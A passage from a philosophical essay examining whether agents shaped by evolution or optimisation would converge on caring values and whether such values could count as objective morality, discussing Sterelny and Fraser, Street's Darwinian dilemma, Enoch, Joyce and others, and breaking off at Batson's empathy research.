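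Critics pointed out that the pebble-sorters could defend themselves in the same way, by saying that they sort pebbles because it is p-right and not because they happen to be pebble-sorters. One reader thought this left the two species with only force to settle a conflict. Yudkowsky can reply that a second standard does not make "right" any less definite. But his account still implies that morality is not binding, since a pebble-sorter could understand the word "right" perfectly and have no reason to do what is right.

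Another reader offered a stronger defence, suggesting that human morality approximates mathematical truths about how agents can achieve well-being and cooperate, just as human counting approximates truths about numbers. A shepherd who recites "one, two, seventeen, six" as his sheep go by is not counting, and likewise the pebble-sorters are not doing morality. Cooperation and well-being also help agents achieve more of both, whereas a prime heap does not help anyone build the next one.

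If morality is by definition about cooperation and well-being, then pebble-sorting is not a rival morality, and it would be misleading to call ours one arbitrary morality among many. But the shepherd has made a mistake only if he was trying to count his sheep, and the pebble-sorters are not trying to find out how agents can live well together. They are interested in a different subject, and their beliefs about it are just as mathematical and true.

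Truths about cooperation would still be useful to the pebble-sorters. Suppose that humans own a quarry and the pebble-sorters own farmland. Both could gain for centuries by trading food for pebbles. The pebble-sorters would then understand cooperation very well, but they would still hate to see humans waste good pebbles on a hospital wall. If they became strong enough to seize the quarry safely, their understanding of cooperation would not give them a reason to hold back. So the comparison with counting shows only that morality and pebble-sorting are different subjects, and that morality contains more useful advice. To show more than that, a defender would have to argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation.

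### Whether reflective agents would agree

Agents with different goals might come to agree by thinking carefully. Such agreement would be better evidence of a moral fact than convergence by selection, in which caring agents could replace the others without anyone changing their mind. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that most people with power are unlikely to come to understand what is truly good and want to promote it, even in reasonably good conditions and with superintelligent advisers.

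They consider present agreement weak evidence. Almost everyone values health, partly because it is useful for so many other goals, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks satisfying preferences matters can both support hospitals. With much better technology, the first might want to create beings in constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might regard as a waste.

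People also adjust their views to those around them. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And most people have done very little moral reflection. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

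Moral progress does not settle whether goals are objective or arbitrary either. We judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. Much of the improvement also happened because victims of injustice protested. Chickens can't protest, and people may one day design digital minds that never complain.

If moral realism is true, Forethought expects people to agree more in their moral beliefs but not necessarily in their actions, because the true morality might seem alien to most people. If moral beliefs always motivate action, people may avoid learning truths that would oblige them to make sacrifices. Otherwise, they may learn the truth and act as they did before.

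If realism is false, agreement is harder to reach because of "free parameters", questions that reasoning leaves open. Suppose that two people both accept classical utilitarianism after reflection, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. They still have to decide which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They also need rules for reflecting, such as how much weight to give intuition against simplicity. If there were only five such questions, each with three reasonable answers, two people who chose independently and at random would have a 1 in 243 chance of agreeing on all five.

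This standard is demanding because MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to make the whole future nearly as good as possible. People who disagree about which pleasures are best can still all want to relieve pain, so humans might agree on that much. But most humans who reflect on pain already care about it to some extent, whereas the paperclip-maker doesn't. Unless moral facts motivate anyone who grasps them, further reflection may only help it make more paperclips.

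## Whether moral facts could be facts about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser give the most developed argument that moral facts are facts about cooperation. If they are right, a caring disposition would be moral to the extent that it belongs to a good way of cooperating, so biologists and economists could help to test the fifth premise.

### Sets of rules that work

They first argue that some practices sustain cooperation and others destroy it, whatever anyone thinks of them. Ostrom's conditions for managing a shared fishery are one example.

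As another example, suppose a monkey finds a tree with 30 ripe fruits. It can eat six, and birds will take the rest by morning. If finders keep quiet, the troop gets six fruits. If the finder eats its fill and then calls the others, the troop gets all 30 and the finder loses nothing. If the finder has to call at once and the strongest monkeys drive it away, the troop gets 30 fruits the first time, but soon no monkey searches. The rule of eating first and then calling works best, and it would still work best if every monkey believed in keeping quiet.

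Sterelny and Fraser argue that people who recognised such facts tended to do better, so moral thinking evolved partly to track them. They describe three ways this can happen. One is through feelings. A child who shares a toy sees a friend's pleasure, feels some of it too, and notices how pleasant that is, while hurting the friend has the opposite effect. People can also observe whether others living under different rules help each other or feud. Finally, communities whose customs keep the peace tend to do better than others, so their customs spread. Sterelny and Fraser argue that if cooperation had depended on different things, people would have come to hold different moral beliefs.

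They conclude that moral truths are "maxims that are members of near-optimal normative packages". A package is a set of norms, and it is near-optimal if adopting it would help to produce large gains from cooperation, distributed fairly enough that almost everyone has an incentive to keep cooperating.

Whether a maxim is true therefore depends on the other maxims in its set. "Call when you find fruit" is a good rule where the finder eats first and a bad one where the strongest take everything. Sterelny and Fraser compare this to how beliefs relate to the brain. A brain's organisation limits what a person can believe, but no particular group of neurons has to correspond to the belief that it is raining.

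They also expect the best package to vary with a group's size, diversity and way of life. Two groups could then live by different moralities that were both true, so moral facts of this kind could be stance-independent without being the same everywhere.

These facts do not have to favour kindness, either. Sterelny and Fraser think that "do not be cruel" probably belongs to most good packages. But when a reader of their paper suggested that some good packages might encourage cruelty, they accepted that a good package might include taking pleasure in the pain of bullies and free riders, if this made people more willing to punish them.

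### Ancient astronomy and witch-hunts

Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of morality, which they explain by comparing morality with ancient astronomy. In about AD 200, people around the Mediterranean had a badly wrong theory of astronomy, in which the sun and moon were planets and the earth was not. But many of their everyday observations were right. They could recognise the same stars from night to night, and they used them to navigate and keep track of the seasons.

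Beliefs about witches had no such success. Burning witches did not prevent crop failures, so it failed even by the witch-hunters' own standards. Some food taboos succeed only partly. Certain Amazonian peoples forbid pregnant women to eat fish that prey on other fish, and these fish do contain more toxins. The taboo protects the women, but it doesn't help anyone recognise toxins in other foods.

Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs are more like the astronomy. Someone with no theory of cooperation can still see that honesty and fairness matter in a partner, and will do better by choosing partners who have them. A few people with good norms can also improve life in a family or workplace, even if they can't change the wider society.

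But morality has other functions, which can preserve mistakes. Shared norms let people predict one another and show who belongs to the group. If custom forbids men to talk to women, a man who does so seems unpredictable, and others may condemn a man merely for thinking the custom wrong. Stargazers were under less pressure to share their neighbours' errors. Powerful people also shape norms to suit themselves. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that moral beliefs may have tracked the facts better among early foragers than in the first states, which were much more unequal.

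The comparison makes it plausible that moral beliefs contain information about cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that this information makes them moral. Astronomy helps a sailor reach a port but not decide whether the voyage is worth making. Facts about cooperation might likewise help people achieve their aims without showing which aims are good.

Sterelny and Fraser write that "the motivational force of any moral claim is extrinsic to its content". Facts about cooperation motivate us because of deep and fairly inflexible features of typical human personalities, and a creature without those features could know the same facts without being motivated by them.

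### Other accounts of moral truth

In Sterelny and Fraser's account, empathy helps people learn which norms are good but does not make those norms true. Stingl and Collier (2020), in *Evolutionary Moral Realism*, give empathy a larger role. They argue that moral values originate in recurring features of the environments where social, intelligent animals cooperate, such as opportunities to help others and respond empathetically to their needs. On their view, fairness and empathetic caring are real goods that exist whether or not any animal has beliefs about them, and a claim that something is morally good is true if it correctly identifies such a good. Of the theories compared here, theirs comes closest to the fifth premise, because caring is itself one of the goods and not only a way of finding them.

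Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, defends the theory of his book *The Ethical Project*. He thinks ethics began as a remedy for the fragile altruism of early humans, who often failed to respond to one another's wishes and feelings ("altruism failure"). On his account, a change in a community's ethics is progressive if it solves such problems better. A moral claim is true if people would adopt it in a progressive change and keep it through all the progressive changes that followed. His main example is the claim that telling the truth is generally good and lying generally bad. He expects people to keep some version of this for as long as they live together and need information from each other.

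Kitcher holds that ethical truth has no source outside the community's decisions, so his view is not moral realism. Empathy can prompt people to reconsider a rule, but it doesn't show that changing the rule would be progress. Kitcher discusses John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who opposed slavery. Even if Woolman felt a slave's suffering, he still had to answer the arguments other devout people had used to convince themselves that the suffering didn't matter.

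In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier derived morality from bargaining. His agents take no interest in one another's interests, so empathy has no part in the derivation. Each agent measures its concession as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and a fair bargain makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. If one monkey could gain up to ten fruits from a joint project and another up to four, and they can trade one monkey's gains for the other's at a constant rate, the first gets five and the second two. Gauthier was more concerned with which constraints are justified than with which moral claims are true. In his view, a constraint is justified if rational agents would agree to it from a starting point where nobody has profited by making others worse off. Like Frank, he thought that people disposed to keep their agreements can do better than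 cheats if others can recognise that disposition.

Faria and Campos (2021), in *Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law*, note that moral rules can be adaptive or maladaptive, and argue that the adaptive ones are likely to reflect objective moral truths, which we can identify through selection among groups with different cultures. By this standard, an adaptive rule that suppresses empathy has as much claim to truth as an adaptive rule that requires it.

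### From "is" to "ought"

Critics of these theories can deny that facts about cooperation are moral facts, or grant that they are but deny that everyone has a reason to act on them. The oldest objection can support either position. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first.

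For example, "Calling brings the troop more fruit" does not imply "This monkey ought to call". The argument needs a further premise that already contains an "ought", such as "A monkey ought to do whatever brings the troop more fruit".

Sterelny and Fraser can reply that they are proposing an identity, not a deduction. "The glass contains water" doesn't follow by logic alone from "The glass contains H₂O" either. Chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, and perhaps philosophers and biologists can discover what moral facts are in a similar way. Hume's point therefore doesn't rule out that moral facts are facts about cooperation, but it does show that the identity needs an argument.

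The objection is harder to answer if an "ought" has to guide action. Kitcher states the challenge as finding a sound way to reason from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what to do. He rejects that starting point because nobody reasons from facts alone. People acquire facts and values together and revise both throughout their lives, so he thinks we should ask how a group ought to revise its commitments when it learns something new. For instance, fishers who already want to leave enough fish for their grandchildren have a reason to catch less if they learn that the stock has halved.

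This is a good description of how people usually reason about ethics, but it relies on commitments they already have. A fisher who doesn't care what happens after his death can accept the new figure and go on fishing.

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that goodness can't be the same thing as any natural property. Bloomfield (2023) recounts in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing* that Moore attacked Herbert Spencer for equating "better" with "more evolved", and that most defenders of naturalistic moral realism have since avoided linking biology directly to morality.

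Moore's test is to ask whether something that has the natural property is good. Someone can understand the words and still wonder whether a practice that sustains cooperation is good, but they can't seriously wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore took this as evidence that "good" does not mean "sustains cooperation".

The comparison with water also provides a reply to Moore. In 1700 a person could understand the word "water" and still wonder what water was made of, even though it was H₂O. So even if Moore was right about the meaning of "good", goodness could still be the support of cooperation. Earlier naturalists had already given this reply, and Sterelny and Fraser accept it.

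However, the reply shows only that such an identity is possible. Chemists established that water is H₂O by explaining how water behaves. Facts about cooperation might similarly explain many of our moral judgements, but Millum points out that a property can help explain moral judgements without being a moral property. For example, the danger of infection may help explain why people consider corpses unclean, but germs are not moral facts. If facts about cooperation explain our judgements as well as moral facts would, that may be a reason to think we don't need moral facts at all.

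Evolving Thoughts' *Morality and evolution 2* (2014), a blog post responding to a draft of Sterelny and Fraser's paper, makes a similar criticism. It accepts that members of a society that values cooperation will on average do better, and build better infrastructure, than members of one that admires people who look after only themselves. But it calls this a fact about human survival, not a moral fact. It argues that survival is not good by definition, since it may be better to die with dignity than to live without it.

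The criticism is strongest against theories that tie moral truth to adaptation. *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology* quotes the philosopher Philippa Foot's remark that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but choosing to be childless or celibate need not be. The criticism is weaker against Sterelny and Fraser, because they use "success" to mean that people's own interests go well, and they distinguish this from reproductive success. Even so, a group can serve the interests of most of its members by doing something terrible to others.

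### Slaveholders who cooperate well

Suppose ten planters and forty slaves live in a valley. The planters are honest with one another, lend tools at harvest and bring up each other's orphans. They also take turns on the patrols that catch runaway slaves, and they despise any planter who shirks. Each planter gets 50 units a year and each slave gets 5, which makes 700 in all. If the slaves were free, the valley would not need patrols, and the fifty people could have 16 units each, or 800 in all.

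With these numbers, slavery produces less than freedom would and distributes the output much worse, so Sterelny and Fraser can easily say that its norms do not belong to a near-optimal package. They can class "Return your neighbour's runaways" among the norms that exist because powerful people exploit others.

But suppose slavery were more productive, so that each planter got 70 and the total rose to 900. Hardly anyone thinks slavery would become right if it produced enough, so the case against it now has to rest on distribution. Sterelny and Fraser accept that the size of the gains may trade off against their distribution, but they require the gains to be "appropriately distributed, and hence stable", which gives almost everyone an incentive to keep cooperating.

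Whether the slaves have such an incentive depends on what we compare their lives with. Suppose a slave who runs away has a one in ten chance of reaching freedom, worth 16, and otherwise suffers a punishment worth −10. Running away is then worth −7.4 on average, so the slave does better by staying, which is worth 5. An arrangement like this can last for generations, as slavery often did. Without patrols, leaving would be worth 16, and the slave would have no reason to stay.

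A defender therefore has to exclude incentives that depend on force. They can't justify this by appealing to stability, because force is one way to make an arrangement stable. If "appropriately" means "fairly", the theory gives the right result but relies on a moral idea that it has not explained in terms of cooperation.

The defender could answer that forced labour isn't cooperation, so what the slaves produce doesn't count as a gain from cooperation. That is reasonable, but the planters still cooperate with each other, including on their patrols. If the relevant group is the ten planters, their best set of norms may well include returning runaways. The defender can reply that planters who live off the slaves' work are not a separate group, and that the norms have to suit everyone in the valley. This answers the case of the planters, but not that of raiders who share their loot fairly and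 never see their victims again.

Gauthier has a principled way to exclude force, because his bargaining starts from a position where nobody has profited by making others worse off. He imagines masters who offer to free their slaves in return for a promise to go on serving them. Both sides would be better off without coercion, but once it ended, the former slaves would have no reason to keep the promise. Gauthier still has to explain why people who can profit from force should bargain as though they couldn't.

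Kitcher considers slavery a clear case of altruism failure, however stable it is, because the masters do not respond to what the slaves want. He thinks ethics began in small bands of rough equals who needed one another, so they had to take every member into account. Planters need their slaves too, but they can get what they need by force. Kitcher thinks such hierarchies distort the ethical project and argues that it is more coherent to continue with its original function. He offers this as a proposal for discussion, not as a proof that the masters are wrong.

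Slavery is an even bigger problem for Faria and Campos. If slaveholding societies had conquered and outlasted their neighbours, the rules that made this possible would seem to count as adaptive.

The example of the slaveholders is an objection to the claim that moral facts exist in the form these theories describe. There are clearly facts about which norms keep the valley functioning. The objection is that they become plausible as moral facts only once we have decided who counts and which kinds of pressure are fair.

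### Those with nothing to offer

Slaves at least do work that their masters want. A dying infant, like the island's lizards, can offer nothing in return for protection.

Sterelny and Fraser have an indirect reply, because they think of good norms as simple rules of thumb that work well across many situations. A troop that taught its young never to be cruel might get better results than one that taught them which animals they could be cruel to, and the simple rule would then protect lizards too. But this makes how we ought to treat lizards depend on how easily monkeys learn exceptions. If monkeys could easily learn to be kind to each other and cruel to lizards, and cooperated just as well, a rule that allowed cruelty to lizards would be as good as one that forbade all cruelty.

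Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Someone may love and care for them, but in his theory they have no claim to that care.

Kitcher wants to go further, arguing that because people now affect one another all over the world, altruism failure has become a global problem, and the ideal conversation about ethics would include everyone and their descendants. People who will live in three hundred years can't do anything for us, so our need for them can't be his reason for including them. Being affected by our actions seems to be enough. That standard would also include lizards, and it goes well beyond the mutual need with which Kitcher's history began. He also agrees with the philosopher John Dewey that much moral progress occurred because excluded people became too loud to ignore, but lizards and future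 people can't make themselves heard in this way.

Stingl and Collier may be in the best position, because a lizard in pain can need help whether or not it can help in return. If responding to need is good in itself, morality can extend beyond mutual benefit. But they would then have to explain why responding to need is good even when it contributes nothing to cooperation, so cooperation could no longer be the whole explanation.

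### Someone who understands and doesn't care

Suppose a planter agrees with all of this. He accepts that freeing his slaves would be fairer and that he morally ought to do it. He also sees that freeing them would reduce his income from 70 to 16, and he keeps them.

Sterelny and Fraser do not say that the planter has misunderstood anything. They regard morality as a version of prudence, because most people usually do better under fair rules. Members of an elite might prefer unfair ones. Typical people also follow moral rules without calculating, but the planter may not be typical, or he may care only about his family and friends.

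The planter's indifference doesn't count against the existence of moral facts. Cigarettes cause cancer even if a smoker knows this and doesn't care. But moral facts of this kind are not binding on the planter, and the larger argument probably needs them to be.

One could insist that a moral norm, by definition, gives everyone an overriding reason to follow it, whatever they prefer. Sterelny and Fraser accept that if this is central to the ordinary idea of morality, no moral norms exist in that sense, though something similar would. If the ordinary idea requires less, moral facts may exist without having any authority over the planter.

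One reader of the Evolving Thoughts post concluded that nobody can appeal to a powerful psychopath for mercy, so people who cooperate have to band together to restrain him. If enough people in the valley banded together, the planter would free his slaves, but only because he feared what would happen if he refused.

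## Whether an evolutionary origin undermines moral belief

The first three premises explain, without reference to moral truth, how agents come to care about one another. If this explanation is complete, the monkeys would have come to care whether or not caring was good, and perhaps we would have too. Stronger evidence for those premises may therefore leave less reason to accept the last two. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that the causes of a belief give no reason to think it true.

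An evolutionary cause doesn't by itself discredit a belief. Selection presumably gave monkeys some ability to count. If two eagles fly into a tree and only one flies out, a monkey that thinks the tree is empty is likely to be eaten. We can't explain why counting correctly helped without mentioning the eagle that was still there, so the explanation gives us a reason to trust the ability. A debunker has to show that the same isn't true of moral beliefs.

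### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street gives the best-known evolutionary debunking argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against the view that some things are good, or worth doing, independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would hold after reflection.

Street's opening premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they should protect their own lives, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return kindness. Creatures who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. In Street's account, selection influenced moral opinions indirectly. It acted on simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and these influenced the judgements that people later put into words. Male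 lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon accept them as mates. If we had evolved more like lions, we would presumably judge infanticide differently.

A realist then has to say how selection is related to moral truth. If there is no relation, our values could match the truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If selection settled twenty basic values without regard to the truth, and each independently had an even chance of being right, the chance of all twenty being right would be about one in a million. Real values don't meet these conditions, but it would still be a remarkable coincidence if they were right.

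Selection may instead have favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. She prefers a rival account, on which a moral judgement links a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. On this account, monkeys that feel they must feed their young do feed them, and so leave more descendants.

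The rival account doesn't need moral truths. It also explains how the judgements helped, whereas it is unclear how an animal would benefit from grasping a moral truth, which can't harm it as a fire or a predator can. And it explains judgements that many of us now reject. People readily favour their own group over outsiders, which is much less puzzling if selection favoured helping relatives and those likely to help in return than if it gave us true moral beliefs.

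Street concludes that we should give up realism and keep most of our moral beliefs. In her view, things are valuable because creatures value them, so it is no coincidence that selection led us to value what is valuable. People can still make mistakes about what is valuable. A man who thinks outsiders matter less is wrong if he would abandon that view after testing it against everything else he values. But creatures who started with different values might correctly reach different conclusions.

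She adds that one could construct the same dilemma from any sufficiently thorough causal explanation of our values. Explaining our values by customs or rewards instead of natural selection therefore doesn't remove the dilemma for the larger argument.

Some critics doubt Street's opening premise. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether morality is a product of natural selection at all. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, uses incest to show how much an instinct can differ from a moral rule. People may have evolved an aversion to sex with those they grew up with, but the taboo is about siblings and applies to other people's conduct as well as one's own. This objection is of little use to a defender of the larger argument, who already assumes that optimisation produced the disposition to care.

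### The badness of pain

Pain looks like the hardest case for Street, since it seems obvious that agony is bad whatever anyone thinks. She asks whether a sensation would still be a pain if the creature that had it didn't mind it. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. If this still counts as pain, it is hard to insist that it is bad for them in itself. If it doesn't, then minding the sensation is part of what makes it a pain, and its badness depends on the sufferer's attitude.

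A realist can accept this and give up very little. If a monkey minds a sensation, that sensation may be bad for the monkey because the monkey minds it, whatever anyone believes about value. Street counts minding a sensation as an evaluative attitude, so this isn't realism by her definition, but some realists would be content with it. However, it establishes only that pain is bad for the one who has it. The larger argument needs the more ambitious claim that one creature's pain gives others a reason to relieve it, which Street deliberately sets aside.

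### Unjustified beliefs and useful illusions

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Discovering that your belief came from such a pill wouldn't show that it was false, but you would have no grounds for an opinion either way until you checked a history book. Joyce thinks that learning how our moral beliefs evolved should have the same effect. He thinks we can explain these beliefs without supposing that any of them are true, just as we can explain why people believed in witches without supposing that there were any. Street wants to save moral beliefs by giving up realism, but Joyce concludes that the beliefs are unjustified.

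Joyce's argument works only if this explanation is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a realist who thinks people have grasped some moral truths has no reason to accept that it is complete.

The philosopher Michael Ruse goes further than Joyce and regards objective morality as an illusion that selection gave us because it makes us cooperate better. A monkey that shared fruit only because it liked sharing might stop when it was hungry, while one that believed everybody was obliged to share would be more likely to continue. Selection could therefore favour the belief even if no such obligation existed. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because selection may also have produced our sense that caring is not arbitrary.

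But a useful belief can also be true. Lillehammer (2003), in *Debunking morality*, distinguishes several ways in which discoveries about morality might undermine moral judgements, including showing that they rest on ignorance or false belief. Ruse's evolutionary story shows, at most, that we would believe in objective duties whether or not there were any. That doesn't establish ignorance or false belief, and it supports Joyce's agnosticism better than it supports Ruse's denial.

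### A common cause

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers an explanation of how our beliefs could match moral truths that have no effect on anything. He proposes that something else accounts for both the beliefs and the truths, just as two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other because somebody set them both. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation.

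Enoch's third factor is that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive, such as a monkey's belief that it is good to warn others about eagles. If survival is good, then warning others is good, at least to that extent, and the monkey's belief is true. Selection pushed the monkeys towards this true belief because what it favours happens to be good, even though it didn't detect the truth.

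The philosopher Erik Wielenberg makes a similar argument about rights. If certain mental abilities give a being rights, and a being needs those abilities to believe it has rights, then any being that believes it has rights is correct.

Critics reply that these explanations assume what is in doubt. Selection would have led us to believe that survival is good whether or not it is, so Enoch can't simply rely on that belief. Yudkowsky's child-eating aliens could likewise argue that eating their young is good because it has kept their society alive and survival is good.

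A defender of Enoch can answer that we have to rely on our faculties even when we check them. For example, we test our eyesight with charts we read with our eyes. But eyesight can fail such a test, as when someone discovers that they are colour-blind. A species' moral beliefs would hardly ever fail the test of a third-factor explanation, because almost any evolved species will approve of whatever has kept it alive. If species with opposite moralities would all pass, passing is little evidence for our own morality.

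Even if survival is good, Enoch's explanation doesn't support universal care. A belief that lizards don't matter may help monkeys survive, because monkeys eat lizards. If the survival of lizards is good too, selection has pushed the monkeys towards a false belief.

### Reflection

Another reply is that people can reach moral truths by reasoning, whatever their evolved feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral beliefs with the belief that there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000. If someone believes this because she has followed a proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime between it and its double, we explain her belief by the proof rather than by her ancestors' survival. Selection gave humans general intelligence, which they now use to discover truths that never helped anyone reproduce.

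Moral reflection might work in the same way. Someone who condemns human trafficking because of the suffering it causes may have recognised what makes it wrong. People can also correct tendencies they know they have. Someone who learns that evolution disposed us to favour our own group can decide that this favouritism is unwarranted. Darwin's bee-people might also question their duty to kill their brothers.

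Street had anticipated this reply. When people reflect on their values, they always test some against others. If most of the values they start with are wrong, reflection may make their values more consistent but no truer. Someone may reject favouritism because she thinks that everyone's suffering matters equally, but selection may also have shaped her concern about suffering. The encyclopedia answers that Street assumes that evolution has contaminated all our moral thinking, when that is what she needs to prove.

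That answer shows that Street has not refuted the realist, but the comparison with mathematics gives the realist only limited reassurance. Mathematicians who disagree about a proof can usually find the step where one of them went wrong, whereas people who disagree about whether a lizard's pain matters may have reasoned without error from different assumptions.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use the appeal to reflection to defend universal care. They think evolution explains away our partiality towards family and friends, but not the principle that we should promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. They credit that principle to reason because selection is unlikely to have favoured it. A defender of the larger argument, on which selection produces universal care, might welcome their conclusion but can't use their reasoning, which depends on selection not having produced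 it.

Their opponents can also give an evolutionary explanation of impartiality. In small bands, where almost everyone a person met was a potential partner, selection may have favoured fairly indiscriminate sympathy, which people later extended to strangers for the sake of consistency. Nobody knows whether this happened. Cofnas argues that a merely possible explanation is enough to debunk a belief, because it makes moral facts unnecessary. The encyclopedia disagrees. It argues that it matters whether the explanation is true, and that if possible explanations were enough, they would count equally against partial and impartial moralities.

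Cofnas also describes how reasoning could have shaped our instincts. Early humans might have worked out that bullying was wrong and punished bullies. Over many generations, people with a conscience would have left more children, and human feelings would have come to match a truth their ancestors had discovered. Cofnas thinks this was possible but probably didn't happen. A simpler explanation is that people punished bullies because nobody wanted to be bullied.

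### Which kinds of realism survive

Much of the case against the tracking account depends on moral truths having no practical effects. For Sterelny and Fraser, moral facts are facts about which norms sustain cooperation, and a group that gets them wrong will suffer for it. David Copp similarly grounds moral truths in the codes that would enable societies to meet basic needs such as internal harmony and peace with their neighbours. On either theory, selection might plausibly favour creatures whose moral beliefs were roughly right. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) also defends a tracking relation, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed.

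Street replies that this only moves the problem. Even if selection taught people which norms sustain cooperation, they still have to determine that these facts are the moral ones, and they do so by consulting their evolved values. The bee-people might identify rightness with whatever keeps the hive productive. If they and we can both be correct, then what counts as moral depends on each species' attitudes, a view Street classes as antirealist. Yudkowsky's account of "right" and "p-right" is of this kind. If only one species can be correct, selection gives no reason to think it is ours.

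The naturalist can therefore explain how people came to know a lot about cooperation, but not how they know that morality is about cooperation.

Street's dilemma is most damaging to realists who think that moral truths are independent of every attitude and have no effects, yet trust evolved feelings to reveal them. Realists who rely on reflection are in a stronger position if they can explain how reflection gets beyond the values it starts with. T. M. Scanlon defends a "relaxed" realism, on which each subject has its own standards of truth, so truths about reasons need not be like truths about physical objects. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that his view needs no tracking relation and so avoids the dilemma as Street states it, but that it faces another version.

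### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement between separate populations does not support moral realism if selection alone makes that agreement equally likely with or without stance-independent moral truths. Suppose that both troops of monkeys come to care about every creature that can feel, and that selection alone makes this convergence 80% likely in either case. Out of a hundred equally likely worlds, fifty with moral truths and fifty without, the troops will converge in forty of each kind. An observer who learns that they have converged can rule out ten worlds of each kind, so the chance that there are moral truths is still one half.

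Agreement is evidence of moral truths only if it is more likely when they exist than when they don't. Suppose the monkeys can reflect and that, where moral truths exist, reflection produces agreement in half of the pairs of troops that selection would have left in disagreement. The troops then agree in 45 of the fifty worlds with moral truths and in 40 of the fifty without, so agreement raises the chance of moral truths from 50% to about 53%.

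The same agreement would be much better evidence for moral truths if selection made convergence only 20% likely. The troops would then converge in thirty worlds with moral truths and ten without, so the chance that a world with convergence has moral truths would rise to 75%. Strengthening the third premise therefore weakens the case for realism. If optimisation always led to the same disposition, as that premise claims, convergence would be no evidence for moral truths.

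The calculation changes if moral facts are facts about cooperation. We are then unsure whether one set of norms works best for both troops or many sets work equally well. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and the troops have an 80% chance of converging if one set works best and a 20% chance otherwise. In a hundred worlds, we would expect them to converge in forty where one set works best and in ten where many work equally well. Convergence therefore raises the chance that one set works best from 50% to 80%, so it is good evidence of facts that this theory counts as moral.

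But agreement doesn't support the theory itself, because norms work just as well whether or not it is correct to call them moral. Someone who gives the theory a 30% chance of being true should still give it 30% after seeing the troops agree. The chance that both one set of norms works best and the theory is true rises from 15% to 24%, but no amount of agreement could raise it above 30%.

### Moral progress

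The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that selection does not explain some recent moral agreement. Countries with very different traditions have moved towards liberal values. Slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal almost everywhere, and women have gained the vote in nearly every country that holds elections. Genetic evolution is much too slow to account for these changes. According to Cofnas, Huemer argues that the best explanation is that people have come to recognise liberalism as objectively correct.

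Cofnas explains convergence on liberalism without appealing to moral truth. Many people support liberal values because they benefit from them. Societies also become better at suppressing violence as they grow richer, and their members find it easier to empathise with others. Cofnas argues that moral beliefs based on empathy are open to an evolutionary debunking argument of their own, and concludes that the convergence supports neither realism nor antirealism.

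Self-interest explains why slaves wanted freedom, but not why people who had never been slaves campaigned for it. Much of Cofnas's explanation therefore rests on empathy. Empathy can correct factual mistakes about how much others suffer. A planter who told himself that his slaves hardly suffered might have learned otherwise by feeling some of their distress. But antirealists accept that the slaves suffered. They deny that this suffering gave the planter a reason to free them that held regardless of what he valued, and his empathy would not show that such a reason existed.

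Countries also influenced one another, sometimes by force, as when the British navy seized slave ships. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent discoveries would be.

One way to test the two explanations is to see whether people keep their liberal values when life gets worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell that humans evolved to be inclusive in safe conditions and tribal when they believe outsiders threaten them. If liberal values depend on safety in this way, Cofnas's explanation fits better than Huemer's, because people don't stop believing in arithmetic when they are afraid. Huemer could answer that frightened people often do things they know to be wrong. A better test would therefore examine what people in danger believe about outsiders as well as how they treat them.

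## Whether empathy can ground ethics

Someone who doubts that evolution makes our moral beliefs reliable might still trust empathy. When a stranger shuts her hand in a car door, you wince, and it seems obvious that her pain is bad and that you should help, however you came to react that way. If empathy can be trusted, a caring disposition might be morality because caring agents notice something about other lives that really matters.

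"Morality rests on empathy" can mean three things. Empathy might cause moral behaviour, as when a boy stops pulling his sister's hair because her crying upsets him. It might be a way of discovering moral facts, if he learns from her crying that pulling her hair is wrong. Or it might justify moral requirements, so that he ought to stop because he shares her pain. One of these can be true without the others. The smell of gas makes people leave a building and lets them detect a leak, but their reason to leave is the risk of an explosion.

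### Helping when it is easy to leave

If another person's suffering distresses you, you can end your own distress either by helping or by walking away. The psychologist Daniel Batson used this fact to test his hypothesis that empathic concern makes people want another's good for its own sake (*Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, National Humanities Center, 2009).

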